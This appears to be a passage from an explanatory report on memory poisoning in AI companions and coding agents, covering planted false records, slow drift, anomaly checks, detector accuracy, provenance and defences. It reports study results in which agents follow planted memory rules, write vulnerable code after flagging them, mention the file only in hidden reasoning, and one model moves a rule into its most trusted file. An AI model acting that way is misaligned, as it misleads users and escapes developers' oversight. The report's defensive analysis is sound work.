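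In the longest sequences, which mixed all four kinds of task, the effect faded in four systems, which had fewer affected tasks after 30 sessions than in the first ten. Letta stayed at around 15%, probably because it keeps a core block of memory in the context window in every session. Many companions handle their most important notes about the user in the same way, so a falsehood in those notes might not fade.

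Existing memories also weakened the attack, much as genuine records did in the work of Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues. When Yang and colleagues first loaded each of the five systems with about 48 ordinary conversations, all five retrieved planted text less often. Letta's retrieval rate dropped from 55.7% to 7.9%, and none of its later tasks were affected. With Memora, only 5.3% of tasks were affected, but they were spread over 45.2% of the runs. A long history with Ana would therefore make a false record less likely to surface on any given evening, but it could still surface eventually.

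Planted text also spread to new records. If an agent retrieves the text and acts on it, an account of that session goes into memory too, and later searches can return the new record along with the old one or instead of it. In the first set of runs, between 18% and 40% of the retrievals included one of these new records, depending on the system. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model may treat several records with the same content as evidence of an established practice.

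A false memory in a companion can lead to new records that are true. Suppose the companion has a false record that Ana quarrelled with her sister, and it suggests leaving the sister off the guest list for Ana's birthday. If Ana agrees, the system stores "Ana did not invite her sister to her birthday", which is accurate but would seem to confirm the quarrel. If the original false record were later deleted, this one would remain.

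### Delayed effects and slow drift

A single check soon after a false memory is stored can easily miss the harm. At the University of Calgary, Hadis Karimipour and a colleague examined 2,614 simulated attack sequences on agents with memory. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, written by one of them for general readers, describes four types of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Some of the attacked agents were hard to tell from normal ones through much of an interaction. In backdoor triggering and slow drift especially, each step could look acceptable on its own, and the effect appeared only in later interactions. The article supports this general pattern but is too informal a source for precise rates.

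A false memory can stay harmless until a later conversation for two reasons. In a backdoor attack, the record is complete from the start but has no effect until a particular cue appears. Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *MemPoison* that records can also pass a check when the system stores them and become harmful later in combination with others. For example, a false note that Ana's sister is abroad until the 20th would seem too ordinary to question. But when Ana tells her companion that she is having a party on the 12th, it may wrongly assume that her sister can't come.

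Slow drift needs no trigger, because the memory store itself moves away from the truth a little at a time. *MemoryGraft* (2025) reports lasting changes of this kind in agents that learn from records of their own past work. Once behaviour has shifted, it may be hard to tell which record is responsible. One test is to remove a single memory, run the session again and see whether the model still does the same thing. *DriftGuard* (2026) notes that if the retriever returned K memories, testing each one takes K reruns. This test would give stronger evidence than a judge's opinion that a reply resembles a stored claim, since a model might have recommended the same brand or guest list without any memory.

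Memories can also drift from the truth without an attacker. Suppose Ana's companion rewrites its notes every few weeks, and the accurate record "Ana was cross with her sister on Tuesday" becomes "Ana and her sister often clash". The next version says that Ana finds her sister draining, and the one after that says she is happier when they don't speak. Each version looks like a reasonable rewording of the one before, and the error would be obvious only to someone who compared the notes with what Ana said that Tuesday.

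## Why oversized and frequent memory writes are treated as suspicious

Security organisations advise developers to watch for unusually large or frequent memory writes, such as one record as long as a chapter or forty new records in a minute. This is reasonable advice, but it helps against only some of the ways a false record gets into a store. For example, the rewrites that turn one cross evening into a lasting dislike would each look ordinary, because they are short and come weeks apart.

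### What counts as an unusual write

A write anomaly is a memory write that departs from the user's normal pattern in size, rate, repetition or source. Suppose Ana's companion usually saves two or three records an evening, each a sentence long and based on something she typed. A 6,000-character record would be anomalous in size, forty records in a minute would be anomalous in rate, and ten records making the same claim would be anomalous in repetition. A record the companion saved while summarising a stranger's email would be anomalous in source, but the system can detect this only if it has kept the record's provenance.

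A record's length has to be compared with the same user's earlier records, because habits differ so much. A novelist who plans her books with a companion might save pages of notes every night. One simple method is to flag any record longer than 99% of that user's earlier ones. As long as her habits stay the same, this flags about 1% of her harmless records. The share of hostile records it catches depends on how long they are. The method also fails for new users, who have no earlier records, and a life story or an import from an old companion is most likely to arrive on a user's first evening.

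A system can respond to an anomaly with a hard cap, which rejects or trims anything over a limit, or with an alarm, which flags the anomaly for a person to review. The sample code in Y-Security's *AI Agent Security Cheat Sheet*, a copy of guidance from the software security non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), has both. It logs a warning when an agent makes more than 30 tool calls in a minute and blocks further actions after 100 in a minute. If a companion saves memories with a tool, each save counts as a tool call.

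Trimming can also create false memories. The same code keeps only the first 5,000 characters of each memory. If Ana wrote a character's childhood story that ran past that limit and ended with "none of this happened to me", the program would cut that line and store the rest, which the companion could later treat as her own past. Refusing the whole entry would lose the story but wouldn't create a false memory.

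### Testing the argument for suspicion

The case for treating large or frequent writes as suspicious rests on four premises:

1. Personal facts are usually short and arrive slowly.
2. Long entries often hold copied documents or instructions.
3. Every stored line can affect many later sessions.
4. Large or frequent writes can push out true records or force compaction.

Some evidence suggests that personal facts arrive slowly. The 80 people who donated their ChatGPT histories to Dash, Wu and colleagues had about 26 memory entries each. But companions can write much faster. Lita, the companion on Slack, saved about 840 records, including notes about itself, while nine people used it for 32 days, or roughly three per person per day. A threshold based on an ordinary assistant could therefore trigger constant alarms in a companion.

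A memory's length is a poor guide to whether its text was copied, because in most systems the memory writer composes the record in its own words. When Johann Rehberger's document planted invented facts in ChatGPT, each fact became a separate short memory. A size check would have missed them, though a rate check could have caught dozens of new memories at once. Length is more informative in a system that stores text word for word, but even there some long records are legitimate, such as session summaries and saved procedures. Guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, therefore advises developers to set a length limit for each type of memory input, so that a session summary has a different limit from a birthday.

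The claim about later sessions is well supported. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes a flaw that Cisco's researchers found in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. A developer copied a project, and the assistant suggested installing some missing packages. Once the developer approved, hostile text reached the assistant's persistent memory and configuration. Through the memory, it also reached the system prompt, which holds the instructions the model trusts most. The text could then influence sessions in other projects, even after a restart. Anthropic later closed that route by removing user memories from the system prompt.

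That danger applies to records of any length, but length adds to it when a retriever returns whole records, because a match on one line brings all the other lines into the context window. A long record about Ana's birthday could bring in a false sentence about her sister, even if that sentence would not have matched Ana's question.

### How a small store fills up

The risk of pushing out true records depends on how small the store is and what the system removes first. Hermes's limit of 2,200 characters fits about sixty records the length of "Ana has fallen out with her sister." (35 characters), or a single long one.

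Capping the size of each record doesn't solve this problem. OWASP's sample code allows 100 memories of up to 5,000 characters each. A hundred copies of the sentence about Ana's sister would total only 3,500 characters, less than the limit for one memory, but would fill all 100 places. The sample doesn't show which memories to remove when the store is full. If the program removed the oldest first, the copies would replace everything the companion had stored about Ana. Preventing that would require a rate limit or a check for repetition.

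True records make attacks harder, so an attacker could first flood the store to push them out. A tight cap leaves less room for planted text, but it also makes true records easier to push out. Lita lost most of its observations about its users because its store was full, without any attacker.

Compaction has similar problems, because a summary leaves out most of the conversation and tends to keep what is repeated. Suppose Ana's evening conversation is forty sentences long, and an email adds one claim repeated in ten more. The claim then makes up a fifth of the text the model has to summarise. A long email can also trigger compaction early, and if the summary has a fixed length, every sentence kept from the email leaves less room for what Ana said.

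Repetition is hard to use as a warning sign because counting repetitions would not separate attackers from ordinary users who repeat themselves. In one of the scenarios in OWASP's guide to threats against AI agents, an attacker keeps repeating a false pricing rule until a travel assistant's memory lists chartered flights as free. But a woman whose father is dying may mention it every night, and it may be what she most wants her companion to remember. Dash and colleagues distinguish attacks that repeat identical statements from attacks that paraphrase the same claim. A program can easily find identical sentences, but it has to compare meanings to find paraphrases, and then it will also flag people who keep returning to the same worry.

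### Limits for security and limits for cost

Published limits differ widely in size and in what happens when a write exceeds them.

| Where the limit appears | Limit | What happens beyond it | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 2,200 characters of memory | compaction | probably cost and space |
| OWASP's sample code, memories | 100 memories of 5,000 characters, kept for 24 hours | trims long memories and stops using expired ones | security |
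| OWASP's sample code, activity | 30 tool calls a minute; 100 actions a minute | a warning at the lower limit, refusal at the higher | security and cost |
| Agent Memory Guard, an OWASP program | 64 KB for a record | a sample policy quarantines the record | security |
| AWS guidance | set by the developer for each type of input | rejects the input and counts the rejection | security |

OWASP's guide recommends quotas and rate limits mainly against resource overload, in which an attacker exhausts a system's computing power or runs up its bills. It recommends checking content, detecting anomalies and keeping snapshots of the store against memory poisoning. A cap set to control costs may still hinder an attacker, but nobody will have chosen the number for that purpose.

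Hermes has a memory limit that can make security worse. It loads its whole memory in every session, so a small store makes sense because each extra character adds to the cost. But Dash and colleagues list the easily reached threshold among the causes of Hermes's high write rates.

The numbers in OWASP's sample code would not suit a companion either. Deleting memories after 24 hours limits how long a planted record can do harm. That may be acceptable for an agent that processes invoices, but a companion with the same setting would forget Ana every day.

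### Four out of five oversized records

Agent Memory Guard is an open-source program that screens everything an agent reads from or writes to its memory. Its benchmark tests size directly as a detection signal. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (2026), the program caught 37 of the benchmark's 40 attacks and flagged none of its 15 harmless samples.

It caught 80% of oversized records and missed only one, so the test must have included only five. The missed record was 58,913 bytes long, just under the 64 KB limit. Help Net Security reports that a further check, for tenfold growth over the previous value of the same record, would catch it in real use. The benchmark could not test this check, or a comparison with the user's normal pattern, because it started every case with a fresh copy of the program and no earlier records.

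Those five records counted as attacks because of their size. Catching four of them shows that the program can measure length, but it is no evidence that hostile records are usually long. The lack of false alarms on the 15 harmless writes is also weak evidence, because a detector that wrongly flagged 18% of harmless writes would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

OWASP's page for the program also lists a detector for rapid changes to memory, which would test how frequently memory changes. The benchmark results have no category for this detector, so they don't show how well it works.

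An attacker can also read the program's rules, since the code and the sample policy are public. Anyone who knows the limit is 64 KB can write 60 KB or split the text across several records. Vaishnavi Gudur, who leads the project, told Help Net Security that the current rules are "a first layer" and that she plans to test them against attackers who know them. A threshold based on each user's own history would be harder to guess, though an attacker could still stay under it by writing very little.

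### When the false record is one short sentence

An attacker rarely needs to write 60 KB. The sentence about Ana's sister would be among the shortest records in her store, and one new record in an evening is normal for her, so neither a size check nor a rate check would flag it. These checks would also miss slow drift, since each rewrite is about as long as the one before.

Syed Hassan Faizan, the Forcepoint researcher behind the scenario of the false travel company, uses a similarly short example in *Beyond Prompt Injection*. The harmful memory is a single sentence of 61 characters. He proposes five signals for scoring the risk of a new memory, all based on its source or content rather than its length or how many others arrived with it.

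Checks on size and rate are still useful against cruder attacks. They could catch a flood of invented memories, a whole document saved as one record, or a faulty program that saves the same note every few seconds. They are also fast. Agent Memory Guard's detectors take a median of 59 millionths of a second, while asking a second model to judge each record takes far longer. A developer could reasonably run them on every write, as long as nobody treats a normal length as evidence that a record is true.

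Devoted users are the most likely to set off these checks. Someone moving a companion between services might paste in a 3,000-word history of the relationship, about 17,000 characters long. OWASP's sample code would keep less than a third of it and, if the history was in date order, drop the most recent part. The user might not find out until the companion failed to remember something from the past year.

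### A thousand false alarms

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when hostile writes are rare. Let b be the share of writes that are hostile, d the share of hostile writes that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless writes that it wrongly flags. The chance that a flagged write is hostile is then

P(hostile | flagged) = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose a companion service handles 100,000 memory writes, of which 100 are hostile. Its detector catches 70% of the hostile writes and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It therefore catches 70 hostile writes, misses 30, and flags 999 harmless ones, so only about 6.5% of flagged writes are hostile.

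The number of hostile writes is invented, but the detector's accuracy is realistic for a good content check. PromptArmor, which uses a large language model to look for hostile text, caught 67.67% of the attacks in tests by Dash and colleagues and wrongly flagged 1.00% of harmless cases. A detector that used only size and rate would probably do worse, because a harmful record can be very short. If only 10 of the 100,000 writes were hostile, the example's detector would flag 7 of them along with about 1,000 harmless ones. In the original example, it would have to flag fewer than one in 1,400 harmless writes for half of the flagged writes to be hostile.

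Requiring two checks to agree reduces false alarms. If a second detector were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, both would flag 49 hostile writes and about 10 harmless ones. But requiring agreement would miss the other 51 hostile writes, and the detectors' mistakes would probably not be independent. A harmless user who pastes in a life story could set off both checks, because it can be unusual in both size and rate.

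These figures favour an alarm over a hard cap. A hard cap would block 999 harmless records to stop 70 hostile ones, and a blocked record may have mattered to the user. An alarm keeps the record until someone has looked at it, but the service's staff would then have to read more than a thousand excerpts from private conversations, which many users would hate.

Users could review their own records instead. If the 100,000 writes came from 1,000 people with 100 each, each person would see about one false alarm. A question such as "Is this about you, or is it part of a story?" would take a few seconds to answer, and the system could use the answer to label the record. But someone who pastes in long histories every week would see the question far more often than average, and might start approving records without reading them. OWASP treats this kind of fatigue as a threat in itself, because an attacker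 can cause it by flooding a reviewer with requests.

The question may also come too late. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) points out that memory writes usually happen separately from the user's conversation, which makes ordinary approval steps hard to apply. A companion that writes its notes after Ana has closed the app would have to hold them for her approval until she came back, and by then she might not remember what she had said.

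### Logs, snapshots and rollback

Official guidance also covers how to find and undo false records later, because any detector will miss some. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, records memory updates in an organisation's audit log. Security staff can search the log and set up their own alerts, but Microsoft doesn't specify what size or rate should trigger an alert. OWASP recommends flagging memory that changes unusually often, but also gives no number. AWS suggests counting rejected writes so that developers can set an alarm for a sudden rise, even if no single rejection looks serious.

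This advice assumes that somebody is watching. A company may have security analysts, but Ana is on her own and unlikely to read a log. A short message such as "I saved 14 things about you today, 12 of them from one email" would suit her better. It would show her the unusual rate and source without requiring her to judge any of the records.

OWASP recommends taking snapshots of the memory and undoing a bad write by rolling back to one from before the problem began. Agent Memory Guard can take and restore these snapshots. AWS advises keeping a history that adds new versions without overwriting old ones, so that an investigator can replay what happened. *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* adds that the history should reveal tampering, and that developers should divide memory by user or session so that one poisoned part doesn't contaminate the rest.

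Rolling back a companion's whole memory store removes too much. If Ana discovers the false quarrel after three weeks, and her companion has been saving three records a day, restoring the earlier snapshot would also delete about sixty other records. Most of those would be true, and some might be important to her. It would be better to remove the false record and anything the system derived from it. That requires a history of how each record came about, which OWASP also recommends. The history could show that the companion left Ana's sister off the guest list because of the supposed quarrel. Ana might still want to keep the note that her sister wasn't there, since that is true.

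Keeping every old version also conflicts with privacy. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* recommends, as its title indicates, getting rid of stored material where possible. If Ana deletes a record about her health, she would reasonably expect it to disappear from the snapshots too. A service could compromise by deleting each snapshot after thirty days. But if a false record first affected a conversation two months after it was saved, every remaining snapshot would contain it.

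## How standing instructions are kept from carrying over

Logs and snapshots help only after somebody has noticed a false record. Developers can also limit what a record can do in later sessions, which helps even if nobody notices. These limits matter most for standing instructions, which are records of how the companion should act from now on. If Ana's companion has a false record that her sister lives abroad, it can be misled when the sister comes up, but a false instruction to leave her family out of all plans would affect every plan it makes.

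### Facts, preferences and standing instructions

A fact describes something, and the companion can use it or ignore it. The companion follows a preference by default, unless Ana asks for something else or the situation clearly calls for it. A standing instruction applies until somebody withdraws it.

The wording of a record doesn't show whether it is a fact, a preference or a standing instruction. "Ana likes blunt answers" could be any of the three. If Ana wants help with a dating profile, the companion can use the sentence as a fact and describe her as direct. If she shows it a cover letter, it can use the sentence as a preference and skip the compliments, but still reply gently when she writes that her father's scan was bad. A companion that used the sentence as a standing instruction would be blunt about the scan too. The difference is whether anything in the current conversation can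 outweigh the record.

"Ana has already approved this" is a harder case. It is phrased as a fact about the past but works as a permission, because a companion that reads it may skip a question it would otherwise ask. In the study by Feng and colleagues, one woman confirms each takeaway order her companion prepares. If a summary shortened "she approved Friday's order" to "she has already approved this", the companion might stop asking her. Nobody could tell what "this" referred to, so her approval of one order could be applied to anything. An approval should therefore name the action, the amount and the date, and lapse once the companion has used it. Dash and colleagues give a similar example from security, in which a planted record looks like a user's preference but makes the agent skip a login check.

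A filter that looks for commands would probably block "Never mention her sister." Yet this might be what Ana most wants her companion to remember, for example if her sister had just died. If it is false, it is also unusually hard to correct. A companion with a false record of a quarrel may discover the mistake by asking how things are going, but a companion following this instruction wouldn't ask. Taken literally, the instruction would also stop the companion from answering when Ana brings up her sister herself.

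Sorting records by grammar would therefore misclassify both cases. It is safer to treat a record as an instruction, however it is worded, if it could remove a check, hide a subject or override what the user is asking for now.

### Where each restriction acts

The strictest rule for the memory writer is to save only what the user asks it to save. This rule would have prevented Ana's original false record, because she didn't ask for anything to be saved. But in the ChatGPT histories that Dash, Wu and colleagues examined, the model had started 96% of the entries without an explicit request, so a companion with this rule would lose most of what its user mentions in passing. The program also has to know whether a request really comes from the user. The marketing links that Microsoft found put their request in the user's own message, and MPBench's conditional commands took effect when the user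 gave an ordinary reply.

The program can also mark outside text as untrusted earlier, in the context window. It puts labels around an email or web page and tells the model not to form memories from what is inside. The labels can be accurate, because the program knows what Ana typed and what came as an attachment, but they only help if the model follows the instruction. MPBench labelled much of its hostile material as untrusted, and many of the attacks still worked.

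Recording provenance means that the writer saves the source and date of each claim, which the retriever and generator can then take into account. "An acquaintance's email of 3 March claims that Ana has fallen out with her sister" is much less likely to mislead a companion than the bare claim. The source also has to survive compaction. If o₁ to oₙ are the trust levels of the texts that went into a summary, a cautious program could give the summary the lowest of them:

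o(summary) = min(o₁, o₂, …, oₙ)

Summarising a stranger's claim then can't give it the same authority as Ana's own words. However, one email would lower the trust level of everything Ana said that evening unless the program summarised her messages separately. Dash and colleagues recommend tracking where information came from and filtering summaries by source, but they did not test either.

A companion can ask the user to confirm a record before saving it, or later, just before acting on it. The question works best if it describes what the record will do: "From now on I won't bring up your sister unless you do. Is that what you want?" Since frequent questions lead to careless approval, a companion could ask only about records that would act as instructions or permissions.

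Expiry dates act on the store. They limit how long a false record can do harm, but often not whether it does any. If a record affects each conversation with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that it affects at least one of n conversations is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A false record about family could plausibly affect 20% of Ana's conversations. If she talks to her companion daily and that record expires after 30 days, it has a 99.9% chance of affecting at least one conversation before then. For a record that affects 1% of conversations, the chance is 26% if it expires after 30 days and 97% if it lasts a year. Short expiry dates suit approvals, which nobody needs for long, but not birthdays.

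Ranking memory below the system's rules affects how the generator uses stored records. If a record conflicts with the developer's instruction to ask before spending money, the generator should follow the developer. This gives no protection against a record that conflicts with no rule, such as one about inviting a sister to a birthday party.

Finally, a program can switch memory off in risky situations by stopping the writer, the retriever or both. A companion might save nothing while it reads a stranger's email, and ignore its memories when making a payment. The program would also have to keep the email out of the end-of-session summary, or the claim would enter memory through compaction. Ana would have to confirm separately that she wanted the companion to remember the date on a wedding invitation.

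### What the companies document

OpenAI suggests using saved memories for anything ChatGPT should always remember. It says ChatGPT keeps these memories until the user deletes them, while details drawn from past chats can change as the system updates what is useful. A standing instruction that a user saves this way therefore does not expire on its own.

If Ana turned off saved memories in ChatGPT, the existing ones would not be deleted. OpenAI says that in accounts with settings for both saved memories and past chats, turning off saved memories also turns off the use of past chats. If she turned off only the use of past chats, OpenAI would schedule what it had learned from them for deletion within 30 days, but keep the chats themselves.

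ChatGPT also has temporary chats, which never create or change memories, according to AI Toolbox (2026), an independent guide that says it checked OpenAI's help pages on 27 September. A temporary chat would therefore be a good place for Ana to open a suspicious email. It can still use existing memories, though, so the false record about her sister could influence the replies unless she chose an "Unpersonalized" option before the first message. The guide also describes a "Don't mention this again" control, which is close to the instruction about the sister. Because the user gives this instruction through a menu, the program can identify it as the user's.

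OpenAI's Atlas browser, which makes memories from summaries of web pages, does not summarise certain sensitive sites, such as adult sites. For other sites, OpenAI says it deletes page contents as soon as it has summarised them and the summaries within seven days. The memories are separate from the summaries, and users can view, archive or delete them.

Anthropic removed user memories from Claude Code's system prompt in version 2.1.50. The earlier version that Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of its memory files into that prompt. When Cisco's researchers planted a harmless rule about how to begin each reply, the assistant followed it every time. Cisco says that the change greatly reduces the risk from planted memories, but does not report how often the new version follows a planted rule.

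But Anthropic did not tighten the rules on who can write to those files. It told Cisco that it fully trusts the user's account on the computer, including programs running under that account, and that users are responsible for checking the software they install. This is reasonable for a programmer's tool, but few people who use a companion app could check its software.

Microsoft relies more on finding problems afterwards, through the audit log in 365 Copilot. Google has added temporary chats to Gemini, according to the title of an announcement that Pulipaka and colleagues cite.

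Most of these controls determine whether memory is on, how long it lasts and who can inspect it. They mostly treat facts and standing instructions alike. In ChatGPT, for example, one switch controls all saved memories, whether they are facts about the user or instructions to the assistant.

### Warnings, labels and attacks that adapt

Pulipaka and colleagues tested four defences that work through the model's instructions. The first was a simple warning not to form memories from requests in outside content. The second was the same warning after a program had repeatedly revised it to make it more effective. The third put labels around outside text and added a strict reminder about them, and the fourth combined the labels with the simple warning. They then ran their original attack and a version adapted to each defence. This table shows the share of false memories about the user that each model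 stored with its memory tool, first under the original attack and then under the adapted one.

| Model | Simple warning | Optimised warning | Labels and reminder | Simple warning and labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% / 93.2% | 0% / 2.6% | 69.6% / 84.0% | 16.0% / 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% / 90.4% | 1.2% / 15.2% | 4.6% / 4.8% | 1.8% / 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.0% / 6.6% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
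| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 86.6% / 98.8% | 6.2% / 64.6% | 4.8% / 3.2% | 3.4% / 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 89.4% / 96.6% | 0.4% / 25.2% | 78.8% / 67.4% | 68.2% / 56.4% |

The simple warning stopped every attack on Gemini and hardly any on GPT-5.5, which had stored nearly all the false memories without a defence. Optimising the warning cut GPT-5.5's rate to 1.2%, but the adapted attack raised it to 15.2%. Kimi's rate rose much further, from 6.2% to 64.6%. (For DeepSeek, the paper's text gives 21.8% after adaptation, while its table has the 25.2% shown here.)

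A developer who tested only the original attack on GPT-5.5 would prefer the optimised warning to the labels. Against the adapted attack, the labels did better, letting through 4.8%, and adding the simple warning to them reduced that further. But on DeepSeek even the combination let through more than half. A defence therefore needs testing on the model that will use it, against attackers who know about it, and again whenever the developer changes the model.

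With either the simple or the optimised warning, all six models still saved things at high rates when users directly asked them to. This is good evidence that a companion can be warned about outside text and still save what its user asks it to. It doesn't show whether the companion would still save things the user mentioned without asking it to save them.

The researchers also tried to detect hostile documents before the assistant could save anything. Their best scanner, Gemma-4-26B, scored above 0.96 at finding the hostile passage. They trained small programs to recognise an attack from a model's internal activity while it reads a document. With as few as 125 training documents, these programs scored above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. Most companion developers rent a model from another company and can't see its internal activity, so the model's owner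 would have to run this check.

### Why plausible facts get past detectors

Many prompt injection detectors look for text that gives the model an order. Dash and colleagues tested four of these detectors on MPBench, counting commands and conspicuous repetition as visible signs of an attack. False facts, invented precedents and planted procedures had no such signs.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless cases flagged | Caught, visible signs | Caught, no visible signs |
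|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% | 28.86% | 10.74% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% | 68.33% | 28.34% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% | 84.44% | 42.50% |

PromptArmor, the best of them, caught 84.44% of the attacks with visible signs and 42.50% of those without. DataFilter flagged more of the harmless cases than of the attacks.

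Adapting the detectors to memory attacks helped only a little. PIGuard caught 46.66% of the attacks without visible signs, far more than before, but slightly fewer of the others. Its false alarms also rose from 0.33% to 5.33%. PromptArmor got slightly worse. Dash and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural.

The sentence about Ana's sister, for example, reads the same whether it is true or false, so a detector that sees only the sentence must give it the same score in both cases. A detector that blocked the sentence when an acquaintance made it up would also block it if the sisters really did fall out. More training can't fix this, because the text doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two cases apart. A system needs other information, such as the source of the claim or Ana's answer to a question.

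PromptArmor may have caught as many false facts as it did because MPBench's attackers wanted things like passwords and skipped security checks. A false fact that serves such a goal can contain an odd web address or bad security advice. An invented story about a family quarrel would give a detector less to notice.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* found an even larger effect of wording. It tested each attack in a commanding version and a politer version that described false facts or made requests. PromptArmor, this time running on a GPT model, caught 85% of the commanding versions and only 6% of the polite ones. DataFilter caught no attacks in either version.

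### Scoring a memory by its type and its source

The same paper proposes AM-Sentry, a defence that checks a memory's source as well as its content. Its policy for saving memories has three levels of strictness, and an optional screen checks memories again on retrieval.

The loosest policy asks a language model whether the memory would be useful. At the middle level, the model gives the memory four scores between 0 and 1: usefulness u, reliability r, origin o and type t. Ordinary code then calculates

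U = 0.6u + 0.4r

V = t(1 − o)

The code saves a memory only if its overall value, U, is above 0.4 and its vulnerability, V, is below 0.6. The suggested type scores are 0 for a fact, 0.5 for a preference, 0.7 for a workflow and 1 for an instruction. The origin score is 1 for the user's own statement and 0.2 for an untrusted email.

Under these formulas, whether the system stores an ambiguous sentence like "Ana likes blunt answers" can depend on how it is classified. If the sentence came from an untrusted email, V would be 0 as a fact, 0.4 as a preference and 0.8 as an instruction, and the system would reject only the instruction. With the suggested scores, no fact or preference can fail the vulnerability test, because V never exceeds 0.5 for either. The false quarrel could also be stored. As a fact it has a V of 0, and if the model rated it very useful but completely unreliable, U would be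 0.6.

The strictest policy has a model score each memory against a seven-point checklist. It rejects any memory that scores below 0.6 for safety. For the rest, it combines the scores for sensitivity, source, contradictions, instructions, verifiability and likely use. A second model then checks for signs that the attack skewed the first model's scores.

The false quarrel might pass even this. If the model rated it harmless and gave it half marks for sensitivity, zero for source and verifiability, and full marks for the rest, it would score 0.45, above the 0.4 needed. The retrieval screen could still stop it, because it excludes unverifiable claims from untrusted sources. That works reliably only if the record's source is stored with it.

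AM-Sentry was tested with five memory systems and four language models, using the polite attacks, which were the hardest to detect. The middle policy still admitted most of them, including 70% to 84% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The strictest policy admitted an average of 15% on GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini, but 77% on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. With the retrieval screen added to the strictest policy, fewer than 12% of attacks affected the agent's behaviour on the three larger models, and 20% did on Llama. Without any defence, an average of about 60% did.

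The measured loss of usefulness was small. With the memory system A-Mem, either the strictest policy or the screen lowered a score for how closely answers matched the reference answers by 0.01 to 0.04 on most models. The score fell more with Llama, because it also blocked legitimate memories, and with ExpeL, a system that learns from past tasks. The accuracy of the agent's actions mostly held steady.

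But the test used a simulated office week of 32 emails and calendar events. The strictest policy gives a low safety score to any memory that could change the agent's behaviour. That makes sense for an assistant that sends invoices, but a companion should change its behaviour when it learns that its user's father is dying. The weights were also chosen by intuition. The attackers didn't know about the defence, and adaptation weakened the optimised warning in the sleeper study, so 12% should not be treated as an upper limit.

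### When the rule is already in the file

Defences that act when a memory is written do nothing about a rule that is already stored. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) planted rules in the memory files of two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They built a workspace for a fictional engineer who used the agent for programming and personal finance.

One rule told the agent to recommend a particular credit card whenever finance came up. This instruction is close to being a preference, because a real user might well like that card. The researchers asked for advice about spending, ran an unrelated session, and asked again. They repeated this ten times with each model, so one run equals ten percentage points in the table.

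| Model | Recommended the card, first session | Recommended the card, later session | Rule still in the file at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 90% | 100% |

Opus never followed the rule but usually left it in place, while Haiku and GPT-5.2 often deleted it themselves. In one case Opus offered to delete the rule, telling the user that it looked like an injection because it contradicted another rule, was in the wrong file and had oddly emphatic wording. A false instruction without those faults would be harder to spot.

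If a companion leaves a suspicious rule in its memory file, the rule could still affect a later session with a weaker model, such as the cheaper one an app might switch to when the user reaches a usage limit. But if it deletes anything suspicious, it might delete a grieving user's request to "never mention my sister." It could instead set the rule aside, stop using it, and ask the user about it.

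A model can also give a record more authority without an attacker's help. Another planted rule told GPT-5.2 to install an outdated software package. The model didn't install it, but moved the rule from an ordinary notes file to the most trusted file in the workspace. Ranking memory below the system's rules would do little if the model could promote its own records like this.

Gadgil and colleagues report that outside text rarely got an agent to overwrite the files that hold its working rules. This finding comes from an initial exploration, not the main experiments. Memory tools, by contrast, are meant to save new facts during a conversation, and the models in the sleeper study readily did so.

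Even an agent that recognises a bad rule may follow it. Santos de Moura and Güler (2026), in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, planted advice in memory files to remove security checks, then gave agents 36 programming tasks. Claude Code mentioned the memory file in about two-thirds of its final messages. Another agent, OpenCode, mentioned it almost only in its reasoning, where the developer was unlikely to look. Some agents flagged the file as an attack and wrote vulnerable code anyway. A companion that says a memory looks odd may therefore still be using it.

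In the MemoryDojo benchmark, which compared memory designs, Yang and colleagues found that text planted for one kind of task, such as banking, also affected other kinds in four of the five memory systems, though less often. The benchmark tested no defences, but code that limited each instruction to the activity it came from could prevent much of this. For example, an instruction about how to lay out Ana's shopping lists does not need to be in the context window when she talks about her sister.

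There may also be a trade-off between security and good recall. When the researchers loaded the systems with about 48 ordinary conversations and later asked a question about them, A-MEM and Memora answered most accurately, at 77% and 75%. The planted text also affected a larger share of later tasks in these two systems than in the others, though only about 5% in each. Five systems are too few to establish a pattern, but a retriever good at finding old material will tend to find planted material as well.

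### Rules in code and rules in prompts

A model may or may not follow a rule written in its prompt. GAIA's rule about evidence is a prompt rule, and so are the warnings in the sleeper study, which worked perfectly on some models and barely at all on others. A rule written in code takes effect every time, provided the program has the information it needs.

AM-Sentry shows why that condition matters. Its code applies fixed thresholds, but a language model supplies most of the scores. With Llama, the strictest policy admitted 77% of the attacks because the code correctly applied the thresholds to inaccurate scores.

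Code is therefore best for restrictions that depend on facts a program can check with certainty. It can record whether text came from the keyboard or an attachment, delete an approval after one use, block writes in a temporary chat, and stop the model from editing its most trusted file. It can also require Ana to press a button before any payment, and nothing stored in her companion's memory, including a record of earlier approvals, can override that requirement.

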